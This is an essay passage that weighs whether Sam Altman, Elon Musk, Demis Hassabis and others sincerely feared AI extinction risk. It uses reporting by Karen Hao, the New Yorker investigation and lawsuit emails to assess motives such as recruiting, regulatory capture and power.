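Legg's sincerity is the easiest to judge. He raised the danger in his 2008 thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, when most researchers considered the subject science fiction. Someone feigning concern to gain position would have chosen a more respectable danger. His public silence after the sale to Google reflects how freely he felt able to speak there and is weak evidence of what he believed.

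The best evidence about Musk's sincerity comes from what he did in private. Karen Hao, a journalist who interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff, writes in *Empire of AI* (Hao, 2025) that Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on it. She dates his quarrel with the Google co-founder Larry Page to Musk's birthday party in 2013, long before OpenAI was founded. Big Think reports that the two men stopped speaking because of their argument about AI. Musk had no obvious way to benefit from falling out with one of the most powerful people in technology.

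Hao also describes a talk at Stanford, after which a young researcher, Timnit Gebru, asked Musk why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the clearer threat. He answered that climate change was bad but would not kill everyone. Concern about the climate helped sell the electric cars Musk's company made, so if he had been choosing his fears for commercial reasons, he would have ranked climate change above AI.

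Musk also gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015, and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he later gave OpenAI about $38 million in donations and rent. OpenAI was a non-profit, so he got no shares in return. Economists call an act a costly signal when it would be expensive for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. But Musk's fortune already exceeded $10 billion, and $38 million was less than 4 per cent of the $1 billion he had pledged, so the gifts add only a little support to the private evidence.

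Musk was sincere about the danger, but he was also self-interested. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk insisted on controlling a proposed for-profit arm of OpenAI. When the other founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children, Bloomberg reports. Altman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and had a motive to tell this story. If the account is accurate, Musk's fear of one person controlling AI did not extend to himself. His ambition probably had more to do with his choice of remedy than with his warnings.

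### Hassabis and Suleyman

Hassabis's warnings were more alarming in private than in public. According to Hao, he visited Musk's rocket factory around 2012 and told him that AI smarter than humans might threaten humanity. Musk had thought of Mars as a refuge, and Hassabis said, with some amusement, that a superintelligence would follow people there. Musk made the same point about Mars on CNBC in June 2014, which fits Hao's account.

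The conversation was useful to Hassabis, since Musk then invested. But telling a possible investor that your product might destroy humanity is a risky way to raise money, and a founder who did not believe it would have had safer things to say. After the sale to Google, Hassabis told the public that the technology would not be a worry for decades and that it was much too early for regulation. Somebody using fear for publicity would have given the warnings in public instead of in private. Hassabis probably believed in the danger throughout and adjusted how openly he said so to suit his employer.

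Suleyman's lack of alarm about AI in 2015 also suited Google. But he probably meant it, because he was still dismissing the risk of extinction as a distraction in 2023, after he had left the company. There is more reason to doubt that he meant the statement on extinction risk that he signed in 2023.

### Does fear of extinction help AI companies?

Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he accused large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He said their lobbyists could use that fear to argue for licences that small developers could not afford. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made much the same accusation against AI companies.

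This is a charge of regulatory capture, and regulation can favour large companies. Suppose a licence and its paperwork cost $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. The large company could look responsible for supporting a law that also removed a competitor.

*Gods and Demons* (2025), a later chapter of *Empire of AI*, contains a broader version of this argument that doesn't depend on any law. Hao describes two camps in Silicon Valley, "Doomers" who expect AI to destroy humanity and "Boomers" who expect it to bring utopia. She argues that both treat AGI as close to inevitable and claim the moral authority to control its development themselves. She told Big Think that fixating on extinction gives companies a justification for tightly controlling the technology and draws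 attention away from harms such as pollution.

Hao's criticism is fair when a company cites the danger of AI as a reason to trust it to build the technology, as Altman did in his May 2015 email to Musk. But someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can just as well conclude that no company should build it, as many of the people Hao calls Doomers have.

Ng's argument doesn't fit the dates, because in early 2015 Altman had no AI company to protect from competitors, open-source or otherwise. If Ng were right, OpenAI should also have welcomed expensive rules once it had something to protect, yet it opposed SB 1047. Its opposition doesn't settle the question, because the bill exempted cheaper models and would have put little burden on small competitors. A more convincing form of the charge is that talk of distant superintelligence let OpenAI look responsible while it resisted rules for the products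 it was already selling. This fits much of OpenAI's lobbying before 2026, but it concerns how the company used the warnings several years after Altman wrote them.

If warning about extinction were a good strategy for the whole industry, more of its leaders would have done it. When asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train large AI models, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. These examples do not rule out a strategic motive for Altman, though, because warnings that would only cause trouble for an established company might help a newcomer short of money and staff.

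The warnings of independent scientists are a better answer to Ng. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, replied to Ng in 2023 that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the existential threat. In 2015, Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, doubted Bostrom's account of rapid progress, but he later became one of the best-known people warning of extinction. Stuart Russell helped write the research agenda attached to the January letter while teaching at Berkeley. None of them needed fear of AI to promote an AI company. Ng himself has an interest in the dispute because he invests in AI start-ups, which benefit from free models and light rules.

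These scientists show that an informed person could find the argument convincing on its merits. That makes it more plausible that Altman was convinced when he read Bostrom, but it can't show that he was. Even if the danger is real, he could have been repeating the argument for effect.

### The case against Altman

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, they drew on secret memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked there. They also spoke to more than 100 people, most of whom said Altman had an unrelenting drive for power, Mother Jones (2026) reports. Amodei now runs a competitor and Sutskever tried to have Altman fired, so neither is neutral, but many other people made complaints too.

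Marantz explained his and Farrow's theory of the warnings in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Around 2015, he said, the public was tired of technology tycoons who sneered at regulators. Altman instead said "please regulate me", because what he was building was so frightening that it could kill everyone you love. Marantz called this "a counterintuitively very good sales pitch" and thought it worked even better for recruitment. The researchers most capable of building advanced AI were among those most afraid of it, so Altman had to tell them he was as scared as they were, according to many of the reporters' sources. Farrow added that Altman had been very optimistic about technology in general until Musk and other industry leaders grew more apocalyptic.

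In the introduction to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast about the investigation, Klonick describes Altman as selling to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors and the public.

Hao argued in The Diary Of CEO's podcast interview *AI Whistleblower* that Altman wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* for "an audience of one", Musk, whom he wanted as a co-founder. She pointed out that Altman's language closely matched Musk's. She also said that Altman had previously talked only about engineered viruses, so he had to explain in the essay why AI now ranked above them. Musk likewise says in his lawsuit that Altman mirrored his views to win his trust.

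Altman's warning did resemble Musk's. Musk had said at MIT that the biggest existential threat was probably AI, and four months later Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. But both men had recently read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which would help explain why they sounded alike. Legg had also ranked AI slightly ahead of engineered pathogens in 2011, so Altman could have made the same comparison without Musk's influence. Altman had also warned about AI, not just viruses, before then. He had already asked for more AI regulation in *Policy for Growth and Innovation*, and earlier that February he had written in *The Software Revolution* that a small group might build an AI capable of ending human life.

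The timing slightly supports Hao's case. Altman published part 1 on 25 February 2015 and proposed a lab to Musk on 25 May. The three-month gap is consistent with Altman using the post to prepare for the proposal, but also with him being frightened and looking for something to do. Most people whom Bostrom convinced did not respond by proposing to build the technology he warned about, so the sequence is somewhat more likely if Altman had ambitions of his own. A document showing that Altman was planning a lab in February would make Hao's case much stronger, but none has surfaced.

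Altman's surviving private messages about AI from that spring agree with his public statements. That would normally be good evidence of sincerity, but here it is almost no evidence, because the messages are addressed to Musk. If Altman was flattering Musk in public, he would have done the same by email. A frank letter from early 2015 to someone whose support he didn't need would be better evidence than all the messages the lawsuit produced.

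### What attracted people to OpenAI

If asking for regulation was a good pitch in 2015, Altman made surprisingly little use of it. The regulation letter would have been ideal for this, but he put it off until the lab was under way, offered to leave out Musk's famous name, and apparently never released it. This is some evidence against both the view that he saw regulation as urgent and Marantz's theory. "Please regulate me" describes Altman before the Senate in 2023 much better than it does in 2015, when he had no lab to regulate for most of the year.

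In the same June email, which Internal Tech Emails published, he told Musk that public support would help with recruiting. This shows he knew the value of a celebrity's support, but any founder would, so it doesn't help show whether the warnings were sincere.

Altman's own account of OpenAI's recruiting pitch doesn't mention fear. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years, Elon Musk and AI* (2025), he said the pitch was "just come build AGI". He said this was so heretical at the time that it put off 99 per cent of people and left the original thinkers. But he was speaking ten years later, when he had more reason to sound bold than afraid, so this is weak evidence too.

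The founders' messages from the week of the launch are more reliable evidence. On 8 December 2015 Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. That day they exchanged two versions of its opening paragraph. Both promised a lab that would have no duty to make money and would keep AI out of the hands of a few, and neither mentioned extinction. Three days later Altman reported that the recruits were unmoved by DeepMind's offers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

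So the pitch had more to do with virtue than with fear, which matches what Hao says elsewhere. She told Democracy Now!, in *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, that Altman could not match Google's money and was late to the field, so he chose a non-profit with a compelling mission to win talent and goodwill. The choice worked. Marantz said Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. Hao also quotes a 2013 blog post in which Altman, after reading that the most successful people build religions, remarked that the best way to build one seemed to be to build a company. He clearly understood the commercial power of a cause two years before OpenAI was founded. But people who found religions often believe in them, so the remark doesn't show whether he was sincere.

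An email from Sutskever shows that calculation and fear could go together. In January 2016 he told Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that sharing all of OpenAI's research was the right policy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough computers might use the published science to build an unsafe system. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI's openness was therefore partly a recruiting tool, but Sutskever also raised the danger in private, where he had no need to pretend.

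Big Think also quotes Hao as saying that Musk and Altman had an "egotistical motive" from the start, because they disliked Google's dominance of AI and wanted to dominate it themselves. Someone who feared what Google might build would also have wanted to build it first, so the rivalry doesn't show whether they acted from ambition or fear. Hao herself stopped thinking that all the talk of doom was rhetoric after she met people whose voices trembled as they described it. She compares the industry to myth-makers who came to believe their own myths. That may well be true of people who joined later, but Legg and Musk were afraid of AI before they had companies to promote.

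### What Altman gave up

Altman testified that he gave OpenAI $3.75 million when it began and gave early employees shares and similar interests worth "a multiple of that", Bloomberg reports. He has no direct stake in the company, only an indirect one through Y Combinator. This is good evidence that money was not his main motive. But his critics mostly accuse him of wanting power, and giving up shares is a much smaller sacrifice for someone who still runs the company.

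In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work on controlling superintelligence. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got 1 or 2 per cent, according to *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed review of their investigation. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". This is direct evidence that a safety commitment helped OpenAI keep its staff, but it comes from eight years after the essays.

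In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way in China and that OpenAI would fall behind without billions in public money. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised one official that he would follow up with evidence but never did. Altman told the reporters he did not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

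If the officials are right, Altman used a frightening claim he could not support to ask for money, only two years after his essays. The episode is stronger evidence than anything OpenAI did in 2024 that his 2015 warnings were a way to gain position, because habits of this kind usually last longer than opinions. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, a review of two books about him, traces the doubts about him back to Loopt, his first company, where colleagues twice tried to persuade the board to sack him. Keach Hagey, his biographer, says they objected that he pursued his own ideas without telling them. Altman's word about his own motives therefore deserves less weight than most people's, though he may still have been afraid of AI.

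### Altman's defence

Altman replied to Farrow and Marantz that views evolve and that he had to adapt to changing circumstances. Farrow thought Altman said this "not totally unfairly", but found the changes convenient. Biden administration national security officials said Altman used to tell the White House that its order on AI did not go far enough. After Donald Trump returned to office, Altman appeared with him to announce a huge data centre building programme.

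Mowshowitz says Altman played up the risks when that was useful and played them down when it wasn't. He also thinks Altman may have stayed candid for longer than was good for the business, though he doubts this because OpenAI needed to keep employees who cared about safety. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, feared in 2022 that OpenAI's leaders did not understand what they had built, but he later came to think they sincerely believed they were playing with fire.

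Hagey's biography, *The Optimist*, offers some evidence that Altman's fears had a source other than Musk. *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of the book, says that she introduces Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI almost at once. The investor Peter Thiel mentored both Altman and Yudkowsky, so Altman moved in circles where people discussed the danger independently of Musk. Altman also showed a draft of his essays to Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and to Amodei. He could have done so to get the argument right or to be on good terms with the people making it, but he did not need a specialist's corrections if he only meant to charm Musk.

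Even Altman's co-founders, after almost two years of working with him, were unsure of his motives. During the 2017 negotiations over who should run OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and also asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

Farrow sees Altman as a people-pleaser who "very often wants what you want in this moment" and can move easily from one version of reality to another, rather than as a Machiavellian schemer. This is the most convincing account of him, and it means that asking whether he was sincere or pretending is too simple. Altman may have been afraid of AI while he was among people who feared it, and less afraid among investors and officials who did not.

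Altman probably found Bostrom's argument convincing in early 2015 and soon noticed that it gave him something in common with Musk and some of the field's best researchers. Pure pretence is less likely, because he could have impressed them just by warning of the danger, but he also published five proposals for regulating the technology, which his critics have been able to quote against him ever since. Still, his belief was not strong enough to keep him asking for binding rules once OpenAI would have had to obey them. In 2026 he told Farrow and Marantz, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff."
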